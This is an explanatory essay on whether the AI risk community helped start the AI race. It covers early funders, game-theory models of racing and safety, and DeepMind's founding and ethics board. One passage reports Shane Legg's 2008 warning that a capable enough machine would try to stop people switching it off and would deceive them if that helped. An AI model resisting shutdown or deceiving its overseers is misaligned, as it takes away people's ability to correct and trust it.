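# How the AI Risk Community Contributed to the AI Race

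## The charge against the AI risk community

Since about 2000, a loose network of researchers, writers and donors has warned that advanced artificial intelligence could cause a catastrophe, possibly human extinction. Some of them, and some people they persuaded, funded, founded or joined the companies that now compete to build it. Some later supported American limits on China's access to AI chips and argued that democracies should keep a lead in AI. Critics, many of them from the same network, say both actions contributed to a race that the network's members had hoped to prevent.

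Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people, and superintelligence is AI far more capable than people at nearly everything. A frontier lab is a company that trains the most capable models of its time. This takes a great deal of computing power, or compute, which comes mostly from specialised chips. Alignment is the work of making AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend. Much of the fear is that the labs may build superintelligence before anyone knows how to align it.

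In February 2023, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, wrote on Twitter that Eliezer Yudkowsky had done more than anyone else to accelerate AGI. Altman meant it as praise, but it is also the charge against the AI risk community in brief. Yudkowsky is a self-taught theorist who has argued for more than two decades that powerful AI could, and probably will, kill everyone. TIME's *Eliezer Yudkowsky* (2023) recounts that in the same month Altman posted a selfie with him and the musician Grimes, and Yudkowsky began telling the public, on a cryptocurrency podcast, that nobody should build such systems.

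According to Kevin Roose's September 2025 profile of Yudkowsky, which DT Next reprinted, Altman has credited Yudkowsky with a critical role in the decision to found OpenAI and has floated a Nobel Peace Prize for him. Altman's account is good evidence of why he helped start OpenAI but much weaker evidence of whether somebody else would have started something similar, and he may have been teasing a critic. Alton writes in *The end is nigh* that Yudkowsky also helped introduce the founders of DeepMind, now Google's AI lab, to their first funder.

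*The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers*, an essay by an outsider to the network, makes an unfriendly version of the same argument. It argues that the "doomers" inspired the labs they now fear by spreading the belief that superintelligence is achievable and supremely powerful, and that they are repeating the error with governments. On this view, if the US government comes to see AI as the key to humanity's future, it will fund military research, as it has with other powerful new technologies over the past hundred years, rather than regulate AI to a halt.

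### Who belongs to the community

The AI risk community consists of the people and organisations whose main reason for working on AI is the fear that it could cause a catastrophe. Nobody joins it formally. Frazier (2024), in *The AI Safety Community Exists, But Its Impact Is Uncertain*, compares membership to being a progressive or a conservative: shared concerns make someone a member, and no precise definition is possible. (Frazier draws the boundary more widely, taking in people who expect AI to worsen existing social, political or environmental troubles. The charge does not concern them.)

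The oldest organisation in the AI risk community is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky and two others founded in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. It took its current name in 2013. From its founding until 2006, according to *Timeline of AI safety*, its official purpose was to create a friendly, self-improving AI. At Oxford, the philosopher Nick Bostrom led the Future of Humanity Institute from 2005 until it closed in 2024. His book *Superintelligence* (2014) brought the argument about AI risk to a much larger audience.

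Most of the later money and many of the staff came from effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct money and careers to where they do the most good. The largest funder of AI safety work, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), spends the fortune of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. It made AI safety a focus area in 2016.

The AI risk community includes people inside the AI companies, and many of its members have worked for the firms they worry about. In June 2024, a group of current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published a letter warning of the dangers of advanced AI (Burga, 2024, *Employees Say OpenAI and Google DeepMind Are Hiding Dangers from the Public*).

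The groups in the AI risk community have no common leadership and do not agree on what to do. In 2017 Open Philanthropy gave $30 million to OpenAI and $3.75 million to MIRI, whose founder now wants all development of advanced AI to stop. People at MIRI blame effective altruists for supplying early money and talent to two of the leading companies. Defenders of the effective altruists answer that MIRI introduced DeepMind to its funders and first got Silicon Valley excited about superintelligence. Both sides could be right. But the community as a whole never made a decision, so any blame belongs to particular people and organisations for particular acts.

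### The claim that companies invented the danger

The idea of catastrophic risk from AI predates DeepMind (founded in 2010), OpenAI (2015) and Anthropic (2021), so the heads of these companies could not have invented it to advertise their products. People sometimes confuse the claim that they did with the charge against the AI risk community. The mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that an ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, if it was docile enough to explain how to control it. Bostrom published his thought experiment about an AI that turns everything into paperclips in 2003. In 2009, Katja Grace, who later co-founded the forecasting project AI Impacts, spent a few months staying with the people around the south of San Francisco Bay who worried about AI. There were about twenty of them.

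People with nothing to sell were also worried. In 2016 Grace led a survey of AI experts in which the median respondent put the chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, at 5%. The NonZero Newsletter points out that Altman wrote about the danger of superhuman machine intelligence ten months before OpenAI was founded, when his standing in AI gave him no reason to fake concern.

Companies may still have found the fear useful after it arose, because a product that could end the world sounds powerful, and records from the 2000s can't show whether they have. But the direction of influence matters most for the charge, whose proponents say that the fear helped to create the companies, rather than that the companies created the fear as advertising.

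### The main events in order

- **2006:** The investor Peter Thiel, who had begun funding Yudkowsky's institute the year before, joins with the institute and the futurist Ray Kurzweil to create the Singularity Summit at Stanford. A book excerpt in Gizmodo's *Peter Thiel Thinks the Antichrist Is ‘Someone Like’ This AI Doomer* describes how it grew into a prominent forum for futurists and AI researchers.
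- **2010:** Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman found DeepMind in London.
- **2014:** Bostrom publishes *Superintelligence*, and Google buys DeepMind.
- **2015:** Altman, Elon Musk and others found OpenAI.
- **2017:** Open Philanthropy makes its $30 million grant to OpenAI.
- **2021:** Dario and Daniela Amodei, with several other former OpenAI employees, found Anthropic.
- **October 2022:** The US government introduces broad chip controls, export rules that limit China's access to advanced AI chips and the machines that make them.
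- **November 2022:** OpenAI releases ChatGPT. Microsoft, Google and Anthropic bring out rival products within months.
- **March 2023:** The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on extreme risks, publishes an open letter asking labs to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It gathers more than 30,000 signatures and, in Frazier's judgment, does nothing to slow the field.
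- **November 2023:** Governments including those of the United States and China sign a declaration on AI safety at Bletchley Park in England. Two weeks later OpenAI's board tries to remove Altman and fails.
- **September 2026:** Altman says that Donald Trump and Xi Jinping would both win the Nobel Peace Prize for a deal on AI development, and that even shared standards and testing would be a wonderful accomplishment, as Ma (2026), in *Trump and Xi Jinping would both win the Nobel Peace Prize*, reports.
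- **30 November 2026:** Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, want the labs to agree on limits to how smart superintelligence gets, with safeguards in place before each step up, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. This is where matters stand at the start of December.

How much of this list counts against the AI risk community depends partly on whom one includes in it, and Altman is hard to classify. The *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* include a May 2015 email in which he told Musk he had been wondering whether humanity could be stopped from developing AI. He thought the answer was almost definitely not, and that if so, it would be good for someone other than Google to get there first. If he acted mainly out of fear of AI, then a member of the community co-founded OpenAI. But if he mostly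 wanted to build the technology, the community only supplied him with an argument, which gives it some influence but much less responsibility.

### What "race" means

The word "race" can refer to race dynamics, the competitive pressures that make developers move faster, or take less care, than they would alone. It can also refer to race framing, the habit of describing AI development as a contest that one company or country must win, whether or not the others are competing.

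A person can add to race dynamics without adding to race framing, or the reverse. Suppose an engineer leaves a lab after a quarrel about safety and starts her own, without ever talking about winning a race. Her old employer had planned six months of tests for its next model, but it now expects her to release a model in four months, so it cuts the tests to three. She has added to race dynamics but not to race framing. A newspaper columnist who writes that his country must reach AGI before China adds only to race framing, as long as no lab or ministry changes its plans after reading him. If an official in Beijing reads the column, believes it and asks for a bigger budget, the framing has started to produce race dynamics.

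It also matters who is racing. A donor who pays for a second lab in San Francisco intensifies the race between companies, but may have no effect on the race with China. An official who blocks chip sales abroad can intensify the race between states without changing how the two labs compete. The remedies also differ, because one legislature can bind every company in its territory, while two states need a treaty or something that works like one.

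Members of the community have proposed ways to live with both the race between companies and the race between states. For companies, some hope for a race to the top, in which a safety-minded lab at the frontier pushes its rivals to adopt better safety practices. For states, some favour an entente strategy, in which a coalition of democracies gains a lead in powerful AI, restricts its rivals' access to chips, and then offers them benefits for cooperation. They worry that an authoritarian state might otherwise gain a decisive strategic advantage, a technological lead large enough to let it dominate all rivals. Opponents see the plan as that of a China hawk, someone who favours confronting or containing China over bargaining with it. Supporters can respond that the plan ends by offering rivals benefits for cooperation.

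### Three claims inside the charge

People who make the charge usually make three claims, each of which needs its own kind of evidence. They say that members of the community took part in creating the race, that their part made a difference, and that the difference was bad.

Grants, emails and the founders' own statements provide much of the evidence on whether the AI risk community took part. Whether its involvement mattered depends on what would have happened had a given person or group not acted, which can only be estimated. For example, without the introduction to an investor that Yudkowsky helped to make, DeepMind's founders might have met another willing investor a month later, or they might have given up on the company.

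Judging the last claim requires a view about AI as well as about history. People who expect AGI to bring great benefits and little danger will welcome any acceleration, while those who expect catastrophe by default will count every lost year as a loss. Others would accept an earlier arrival in exchange for more careful builders, and their answer depends on how large each effect was.

Replying to Akash in *Scott Alexander reacts to OpenAI's latest post* on the Effective Altruism Forum, one commenter wrote, "Counterfactuals and uncertainties aside, the AI Safety community has created the AGI race." The comment shows how easily the claims merge, since with counterfactuals set aside, "created" can only mean that the community was there at the time. Within a couple of sentences, the comment also moves from companies to states, citing a speech in which Zhu Song-Chun, a professor at Peking University,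 urged China to go all in to beat the United States to AGI. It credits ChatGPT with making the case for investing heavily in AI.

Some of the accusers disagree with one another when the claims are separated. Altman affirms the first two and rejects the third, which explains the talk of a Nobel Prize. *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers* also affirms the first two, but it describes the results as the greatest breakthroughs in AI of its author's lifetime. It argues that the community defeated its own purpose, which could be true even if the world is better off. *What just happened?*, a retrospective on how alignment research came to strengthen AI capabilities at OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic, harshly criticizes the researchers' thinking but says that its main point is not confidence that the acceleration did harm.

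The answers can also differ from one act to the next. The early funding of DeepMind might have made much less difference than the founding of OpenAI, or much more, and a grant that sped up a lab might also have made it somewhat more cautious.

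## Why people who fear a technology may build it first

Someone who expects AI to cause a catastrophe can still conclude that they should build it. The argument usually has four steps:

1. Somebody will build AGI before long, whatever any one group does.
2. Whoever builds it first will do a lot to shape the outcome.
3. The group now in the lead can't be trusted to take enough care.
4. A more careful group should therefore compete, and get there first if it can.

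Altman made most of this argument in a few lines of a 2015 email to Musk about Google. Anthropic has also made it, in a passage that the Hacker News commenter kouteiheika quotes with some sarcasm. The company calls its position a calculated bet that if powerful AI is coming regardless, "it's better to have safety-focused labs at the frontier" than to leave the frontier to others. According to *Anthropic Core Views on AI Safety*, the founders were not confident that AI would go well.

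If the first three steps are right and a careful group stays out, a less careful group will build the same technology. But the conclusion also depends on an unlisted assumption, that one more competitor won't make the others less careful.

### Disputing the premises

People who say that AGI is coming regardless often have a prisoner's dilemma in mind. In that game, each side does better by building whatever the other does, so both build even though both would prefer that neither did. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a LessWrong essay, argues that this is the wrong game. Suppose that winning is worth W, a disaster costs D, and nobody building is worth 0. If the AI escapes control with probability q, then building while the rival holds back has an expected value of (1 − q)W − qD, which is negative whenever q is greater than W/(W + D). If a disaster is nine times as bad as victory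 is good, each side prefers to hold back at any risk above 10%, provided that the other side does too, and if it is ninety-nine times as bad, the threshold falls to 1%. Both sides racing is still an equilibrium, however, so each needs a way to check that the other is holding back.

Members of the AI risk community put q and D higher than almost anyone else, so they have more reason than most to think restraint is possible. But restraint also requires their rivals to share those estimates, and people who argue for building the technology first tend to think their rivals underrate the danger.

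Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, reach a similar result with a model of two profit-maximising firms that can speed up or pause at any moment. A safety threshold advances at a fixed rate, and a firm that pushes capabilities past it exposes both firms to a disaster that would end their profits. At low risk, the only equilibrium is to race. At intermediate risk, the firms may race or pace themselves, and at high risk the only equilibrium is to pace themselves. In September 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for slowing frontier AI development so that safety work could catch up, and Fudenberg and Koh report that Altman, Hassabis and Musk soon voiced support. Two months earlier, Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) had reported that no lab thought it could slow down alone.

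Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reaches nearly the opposite conclusion, that a bigger catastrophe does nothing to deter the race. In the model, the first player to deploy AGI pays a cost I and takes the whole prize W if the AI is safe, which has probability p. If the AI is unsafe, both players lose D. The leader therefore expects pW − (1 − p)D − I, and the follower expects −(1 − p)D. The difference between leading and following is pW − I, which does not depend on D.

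The two results differ because of what happens when a player holds back. In Tan's model, the rival deploys anyway, with the same chance of ruin. The model therefore assumes that the technology is coming regardless, which Tan defends by arguing that the race is already under way. That is more plausible for 2026 than for 2010 or 2015, when members of the community were deciding whether to help start new labs.

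*‘Winning’ AI Arms Races* disputes the claim that the first to build AGI will shape the outcome. It asks what supporters of racing would do with a lead of a year or two. They could sabotage rival projects, bomb them, buy them off, or do nothing and enjoy the growth. The essay is about countries, and a company has even fewer options because it can't lawfully hack or bomb its competitors. A lab might influence the outcome through its example or its advice to governments, but it doesn't need to build AGI first to do either.

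The judgment that the leader can't be trusted is the easiest for an interested party to get wrong. Tan calls the reasoning that follows "benevolent preemption", or the Saviour's Trap. Suppose a player believes its own AI would be safe with probability p₁ and its rival's with a lower probability p₂. If D is the harm a disaster would do, leading is worth an extra D(p₁ − p₂) to that player, because it keeps the more dangerous builder from going first. When a disaster is ten times as bad as the prize is good, believing oneself ten percentage points safer adds as much to the value of leading as the prize itself. Two rivals can each believe they are the safer one, though they can't both be right. Tan notes that Amodei, Musk and Altman have each used similar reasoning to justify their part in the race.

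### How a warning works as an advertisement

People who warn about AGI usually have to say that it is near and will be immensely powerful. A listener may believe both claims but dismiss the danger, which leaves only reasons to pursue AGI. This mechanism underlies the complaint about governments as well as founders in *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers*.

A listener who believes the entire warning may also start building. In Tan's formula, the extra value of leading grows with D, so the worse a disaster seems, the more someone who trusts their own care wants to be first. Tan concludes that the players most worried about catastrophe and about their rivals' standards have the strongest incentive to race. Telling such people more about the danger strengthens that incentive unless it also makes them less confident in their own care.

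Some warnings give nobody a reason to build the technology first. If any superintelligence would kill everyone, no matter who built it, then nobody gains by building one, and each side should hold back whatever the other does. A reader of *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* proposed this game in the comments. The author replied that it arises in the essay's model only when disaster is certain. Most people in the AI risk community have never claimed that disaster is certain. They have said that the outcome depends on solving alignment, so a listener who thinks he will be the one to solve it may still see a reason to build.

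The defence of the warnings is that they were sincere and may well be true, and that nobody prepares for a danger they haven't heard of. Some members of the community did keep quiet about how powerful they expected AI to become, because they feared encouraging people to build it. But silence would have delayed development less and less, because anyone who used the systems could see how powerful they were becoming. If the warnings did promote AGI, they probably did so most around 2010 to 2015, when few investors or engineers took the idea seriously and persuading one of them could matter a good deal. After ChatGPT, the products were enough to persuade people without the warnings.

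### The race to the precipice

The missing assumption, that another competitor does no harm, already worried people in the community before OpenAI existed. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a technical report from the Future of Humanity Institute, modelled how competition affects safety.

In the model, n teams try to build the first AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn uniformly at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own safe win at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's safe win at 1 − e. Enmity, e, ranges from 0, where a team doesn't mind who wins, to 1, where it finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster. When μ is large, capability decides the race and a team gains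 little by skipping precautions.

Suppose two teams don't know anyone's capability, including their own. In equilibrium, both choose the same safety level s, so each wins half the time. Now suppose one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε.

- Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, the probability that the rival was ahead by less than ε.
- Winning in place of the rival is worth s − s(1 − e), or se, so the cut brings in εse/μ.
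- The team would have won half the time anyway, and those wins are now less safe by ε, so the cut costs ε/2.

The gain and the loss balance when se/μ = 1/2, which gives s = μ/(2e). With n teams, each team's chance of winning anyway is 1/n instead of 1/2, and the rest of the calculation stays the same. Equilibrium safety is therefore μ/(ne), capped at 1. Extra teams are dangerous because each team is less likely to win, so it expects to lose less by being reckless if it does.

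With μ = 1, the risk of disaster is:

| Teams | Enmity 0.5 | Enmity 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 3 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| 4 | 1/2 | 3/4 |

At moderate enmity, a race between two teams is safe, but adding a third creates a one-in-three chance of disaster. At full enmity, the risk is already one half with two teams, and a third raises it to two thirds. In that case, making the two original teams less hostile would do more good than keeping the third out. These fractions illustrate the mechanism and are not a forecast, since nobody knows μ or e for the real race.

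The paper also finds, to its authors' surprise, that knowledge makes the race more dangerous. Two teams with μ = 1 and e = 0.5 run no risk when they are ignorant. By the paper's formulas, the risk is 5/9 if each team learns its own capability, because a team that knows it is weak gambles. If everyone knows everyone's capability it is 5/12, because the leader cuts safety when the runner-up is close. Ignorance is always safest in the model, while the order of the other two cases depends on μ and e. (When teams know only their own capability and μ is high, adding teams even lowers the risk, since a weak and reckless team rarely beats a crowd.)

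The 2013 model's finding that knowing more about rivals' capabilities increases risk has not held up well in general. That model assumes that even the smallest lead guarantees a win. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (2023) relaxes this assumption and finds that public knowledge of capabilities is less risky than private knowledge, except in races where small leads are highly decisive. When capabilities are public, some rivals discover that they are far apart and compete less. Fudenberg and Koh likewise find that hidden capabilities make mutual pacing harder to sustain, because a firm can build up a lead before its rival can respond.

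### What the model leaves out

In *Racing to the Precipice*, all the teams have the same motives, so they choose their level of safety in the same way. The model therefore can't include a newcomer who is more careful than the rest, and the argument for building the technology first depends on such a newcomer.

The paper does not model a careful newcomer, but its equations allow for one. Suppose that, with μ = 1 and e = 0.5, two safe teams are joined by a third that always keeps its safety level s at 1. The original teams respond by cutting their safety to about 0.85, and the risk of disaster rises from zero to about 12%, compared with 33% for an ordinary third team. At e = 1, the risk stays almost unchanged at 50%, because the careful newcomer wins only about 4% of the time. In these cases, careful entry does much less harm than ordinary entry, but it doesn't reduce the risk. A newcomer with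 a large advantage in capability would do better, since it could win without cutting safety.

Another model is more favorable to the newcomer. In Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, firms divide their resources between speed and safety. More firms mean more speed and more risk, and in a crowded enough market firms keep racing even when they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. But a firm that can convincingly commit to caution induces its rivals to slow down too, according to UChicago Harris (2026), and a cautious public project can help in some conditions. A newcomer may find that commitment hard to keep, because new labs nearly always start behind. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), players who fell behind chose unsafe development more often, while leaders chose it less.

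The 2013 model also doesn't represent time. An extra team can make the winner less careful but can't make the race end sooner, so the model doesn't address the complaint that new labs deprived the world of years of preparation. Teams in the model can't wait and learn, either. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, find that firms sometimes delay to learn from their rivals' experiments, and that too few may enter as a result.

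### "If I don't, someone else will"

Investors and engineers often apply the first step of the argument to themselves. An investor may reason that if someone else would supply the same money a week later, refusing changes almost nothing and accepting does almost no harm. Even when the facts support it, this reasoning leaves out the combined effect of many such decisions. If a lab needs one backer and has ten willing candidates, each candidate is replaceable, but the lab would have no money if all ten declined.

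Jaan Tallinn, a Skype co-founder who has funded both AI safety work and AI companies, including Anthropic, concedes something close to this. He denies that his investments sped up AI nearly as much as his critics suppose. But he accepts that the criticism is fair if it is aimed at the general policy of investing in AI companies rather than at his individual decisions. He is loosely invoking functional decision theory, under which a person should choose as if deciding for everyone who reasons the same way. He was responding in part to Wei Dai, who helped develop a related theory and had turned down a chance to invest in Anthropic.

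Dai didn't base his refusal on any such theory. He wanted to avoid signalling approval, becoming biased in the company's favour, or taking part in something he thought increased the danger. He suspects that people's decisions are so loosely connected that each person may in effect be choosing for only a tiny group. If so, the policy argument is much weaker, because most venture capitalists never ask whether an AI company might be dangerous, and Tallinn's abstaining would not have changed their decisions. The argument is stronger for a lab's earliest backers, if a large share of them had the same fears and reasoning. Tallinn notes that Dustin Moskovitz has followed much the same policy.

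Tallinn's rule is roughly to invest in AI and spend the proceeds on AI safety. He gives three reasons: well-known founders can raise money without him, he gives more as his wealth grows, and the world needs his giving most if AI advances quickly, which is also when his shares should do best. The rule is an imperfect hedge because he can't easily sell stakes in private companies, so he admits the money may come too late if AGI arrives soon. He also hesitated because investing can look like an endorsement. His investments didn't give him much control over the labs either. Semafor's *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI's hottest startups* reports that he was disappointed when Anthropic and other labs he had funded did not sign the 2023 letter calling for a pause.

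Anyone who uses this defence has to apply it to the benefits as well as the harms. If Anthropic would have raised the money elsewhere, Tallinn bears little responsibility for the competition it added, but he also deserves little credit for its safety research. He can claim credit for the difference between how he spends the profits and how another investor would have spent them. A founder makes a different claim, that someone else would have built just as fast and with less care.

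## DeepMind: the introductions and early money

When Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010, hardly anyone else was trying to build AGI, so they had no careless rival to beat. Most AI researchers treated people who talked about AGI with scepticism or pity. But Legg thought AI might wipe out humanity, and Hassabis hoped a single careful team would build AGI. They met their first big investor at a conference that Yudkowsky's institute had helped to create.

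The fullest account of the company is *The Infinity Machine*, a biography of Hassabis by the journalist Sebastian Mallaby. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' page on the book (2026), Hassabis gave Mallaby more than thirty hours of conversation. Mallaby also drew on Suleyman, now estranged from Hassabis, and on rivals such as Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's first chief scientist. The book is therefore strong evidence of what Hassabis thought and weaker evidence of why others acted as they did. A *Book Review* on the blog Millicosm complains that it flatters Hassabis at Google's expense.

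### What the founders feared

Legg wrote his doctoral dissertation, *Machine Super Intelligence* (2008), in Switzerland under the theorist Marcus Hutter. It builds on AIXI, Hutter's mathematical description of a perfect general agent. AIXI considers every computer program that could have produced its observations so far, gives shorter programs more weight, and picks the action with the highest expected reward. It would need infinite computing power, so nobody can build it, but it gave Legg a precise idea of what real machines might approach. He ended by warning that a capable enough machine with almost any goal would have a reason to stop people from switching it off, and to deceive them if that helped.

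In 2011, when DeepMind was a year old, Legg gave an interview on LessWrong, the forum where much of the AI risk community writes. He called AI his "number one risk for this century", and his estimates of the chance of catastrophe ranged from 5% to 50%.

He and Hassabis had met at University College London, where both worked in neuroscience, and bonded at a lecture in 2009. Hassabis was a former chess prodigy and game designer who had wanted to build AI since his teens. A LessWrong *Book review* quotes Mallaby's judgment that Hassabis "was never part of the Singularity crowd", the futurists who expected machines to overtake people soon. But he shared their assumption that AI would be safest if one project built it, and he imagined elite scientists working in seclusion, like the physicists of the Manhattan Project. Suleyman came from charity and policy work and cared more about uses such as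 health care.

The comparison with the atomic bomb doesn't seem to have deterred Hassabis. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *CFR Fellows’ Book Launch Series*, Mallaby recalled how fondly Hassabis described DeepMind's first office, which was near the pedestrian crossing where the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Mallaby added that every early AI lab began with people saying they mustn't destroy humanity.

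Legg was a member of the AI risk community, so it would be odd to say that the community gave him his motive. Hassabis had his ambition before he met any of its members. Legg may have given him a clearer idea of the danger, and certainly gave him a way into a group of people who already believed AGI was possible.

### The introduction to Peter Thiel

Accounts of how DeepMind's founders met Thiel differ slightly. In the version that Millicosm's *Book Review* takes from Mallaby, Legg brought Hassabis to the Singularity Summit and introduced him to Yudkowsky, who introduced them both to Thiel. Mallaby left Yudkowsky out when he told the story at the Council on Foreign Relations. In that telling, Hassabis met Thiel at the conference and, knowing that Thiel played chess, talked about the balance between the bishop and the knight without mentioning his company. Thiel invited him to his house the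 next day, where Hassabis pitched the company.

Both versions could be true, because a speaker with only a few minutes may leave out an intermediary. But Hassabis was also on the programme. JPT's *DeepMind and Google*, an extract from a profile in The Economist's magazine 1843, opens with him walking on stage in San Francisco in August 2010 to talk about approaches to building AGI. Thiel had helped to create the Summit, so Hassabis had a fair chance of meeting him there anyway. Yudkowsky's introduction therefore probably mattered less than the Summit, where a founder with no product could meet a rich man who was used to hearing about AGI.

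In December 2010, Thiel's firm, Founders Fund, invested $2.3 million for nearly half of DeepMind, according to Blockworks' *Investor relations is shaping the future*, a newsletter that draws on Mallaby's book. At that price, the whole company was worth about $5 million. Mallaby calls the sum derisively small and says Hassabis took it because nobody else was crazy enough to invest.

Hassabis also raised money from David Gammon, an angel investor with no evident connection to the AI risk community. Gammon made the founders pitch to his wife (an artist) and three teenage sons, and the family voted unanimously to invest. Hassabis told Mallaby that he couldn't have got DeepMind off the ground without Gammon. Still, having to pitch to an investor's family suggests that the founders didn't have many investors to choose from.

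Whether Thiel's money counts as the community's money is debatable. He had funded Yudkowsky's institute for years, but he seems to have liked DeepMind because few other investors would back it, and there is little sign that he invested because he feared AI. He later turned on people who did. In a September 2025 lecture, Gizmodo reported, he said the Antichrist of the 21st century would be a Luddite who wants to stop all science, "someone like Greta or Eliezer". The community contributed by introducing him to the founders.

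### Thiel leaves, Tallinn and Musk invest

Thiel's support lasted about two years. By late 2012, according to the LessWrong *Book review*, he had decided that DeepMind was too expensive and too mainstream. The reviewer understands the first reason but finds the second bizarre, since AGI was hardly mainstream in 2012. Mallaby gave a plainer explanation at his launch, saying that Thiel's partners wanted to know where the product was and that Hassabis thought it absurd to ask that about the biggest invention in history.

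Founders Fund had promised $10 million of the $65 million Hassabis was trying to raise in DeepMind's third round. When the firm withdrew, according to Blockworks, he found a replacement only at the last moment, and DeepMind nearly missed payroll.

Jaan Tallinn played a smaller part in DeepMind's early funding than people often suppose. He has called the statement that he and Thiel funded the company "moderately misleading". His investment fund was not in the first round, but it joined the second and third and ended up with about 1% of the company. His biography at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence confirms that he was also a director, so he had more influence than that share suggests.

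Unlike Thiel, Tallinn invested because he was afraid of AI. He had been sceptical of the danger until March 2009, when he talked with Yudkowsky for four hours in a restaurant at San Francisco's airport. He told Semafor that his philosophy was to "displace money that doesn't care", so that AI companies would answer to investors who worried about safety.

The strategy of displacing careless money didn't suit DeepMind well. It requires careless investors who are eager to get in, and in the third round Hassabis could barely find enough investors of any kind. Tallinn's money is more likely to have helped keep the company going than to have crowded anybody out. But his 1% stake was a small part of that support, and other owners listed by LittleSis, a database of connections among powerful people, include the venture firm Horizons Ventures and the entrepreneur Scott Banister. By 2023, Tallinn thought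 the strategy had been doomed, telling Semafor that "Plan A failed."

Elon Musk met Hassabis because Thiel had backed both their companies. At the Council on Foreign Relations event, Mallaby recounted their conversation. Musk said he had the most important project in science, since people could escape to Mars if anything went wrong on Earth. Hassabis replied that his AI would just build its own rocket and follow. After a long silence, Musk said he thought he wanted to do AI too. In 2014 he told a television interviewer that he had invested in DeepMind to keep an eye on AI, not to make a return. Mallaby thinks Musk also wanted to be the dominant industrialist of the century. Musk next tried to buy the company, which fits both motives.

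According to both reviews of Mallaby's book, Musk drew Google's attention to DeepMind by boasting about his small investment to Larry Page, Google's co-founder. If they are right, an investment Musk had made to watch over a dangerous technology helped to deliver it to one of the few companies with enough computers to develop it quickly. The evidence is suggestive at best. Blockworks quotes the first email that Hassabis received from Google, in which the sender wrote that Page had supplied Hassabis's name that morning but didn't mention where Page had got it. Page, whose father had been an early AI researcher, might well have found DeepMind without Musk.

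### Google's money and DeepMind's research

Google bought DeepMind in January 2014 for about $650 million. Facebook had offered more, but Hassabis tested Mark Zuckerberg over dinner by praising other technologies, and found him just as excited about augmented reality and 3D printing as about AI. Musk's bid failed mainly because he didn't have the computing power. Page argued that Hassabis could either spend his career building something like Google or use Google's resources to build AGI. Hassabis, who was sick of talking to investors, thought that was a pretty good argument.

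The sale gave DeepMind access to far more money than the AI risk community had supplied. Blockworks reports that DeepMind was soon spending $260 million a year on staff. Thiel's first investment would have covered about three days of that. Mallaby says that Google eventually put nearly a billion dollars a year into the London lab. No donor or investor in the community could have provided close to that much in 2014.

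The community did not supply the research programme either. Hassabis proposed to combine reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards, with deep neural networks. A prominent AI researcher told him the idea was nonsense. The idea owed much to Hassabis's own work in neuroscience, which had found that patients with damage to the hippocampus, a brain region needed for memory, also struggle to imagine new experiences. He concluded that an intelligent machine would have to simulate possible futures as well as recognise patterns. David Silver, a friend from Cambridge, brought expertise in reinforcement learning from his doctorate in Alberta. By December 2013 DeepMind's system was playing Atari games using only the pixels and the score, and the demonstration helped to win over Google.

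None of this came from worrying about catastrophe. Legg's theory of universal intelligence comes closest to an exception, but Hutter's part of it described how an ideal agent would act and had no safety purpose.

The AI risk community gave DeepMind little money, but it helped early, which can matter a lot when a company is weeks from missing payroll. Its main contributions were a co-founder and the meeting with Thiel, though DeepMind might have found another backer.

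### The oversight board

Fear of AI changed the terms of the sale. Hassabis didn't fully trust Google with what might be the most powerful technology in history, so he bargained for autonomy as well as money. Google promised the founders that it would not use their technology for military purposes, and agreed to set up an ethics and safety board. Suleyman pressed hardest for the board, which some outsiders thought was silly. One machine-learning researcher told a reporter that it smacked of self-aggrandisement, because AI was so far from needing ethical supervision.

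The profile in 1843 magazine, which 9to5Google summarised, reported that Google and DeepMind signed an Ethics and Safety Review Agreement in the year before the acquisition. It gave an ethics board sole control of any AGI that DeepMind made, "whenever it may be created". According to Futurism, Hassabis and his original team would control the board. If these reports are accurate, Google paid $650 million for DeepMind but gave up control, on paper, of the AGI that the company was founded to build.

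The contract had weaknesses, though. That clause covered only AGI, and somebody would have had to decide when AGI had arrived. DeepMind would also have needed Google's computers to run any AGI it built.

The oversight board met once, in 2015, at the headquarters of Musk's rocket company, SpaceX. Hassabis had invited Musk partly to soothe his feelings about the failed bid. Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn, was also a guest. Musk and Hoffman heard DeepMind's plans at the meeting, and by the end of the year both were backing OpenAI. The LessWrong *Book review* quotes a passage in which Mallaby, describing how it looked from Hassabis's side, writes that they used what they had heard to double-cross him. Musk already distrusted Hassabis and Google, and in May 2015 Altman had been emailing Musk about getting to AGI before Google did.

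The board had a basic flaw even if everyone acted in good faith, because it gave potential competitors an inside view of DeepMind's work without binding them to stay out of the field. Hassabis took that risk because he wanted a single project, and bringing in the most likely rivals was a way to prevent others. For the same reason, it could hardly survive the founding of OpenAI, which turned two of the board's guests into backers of a competitor.

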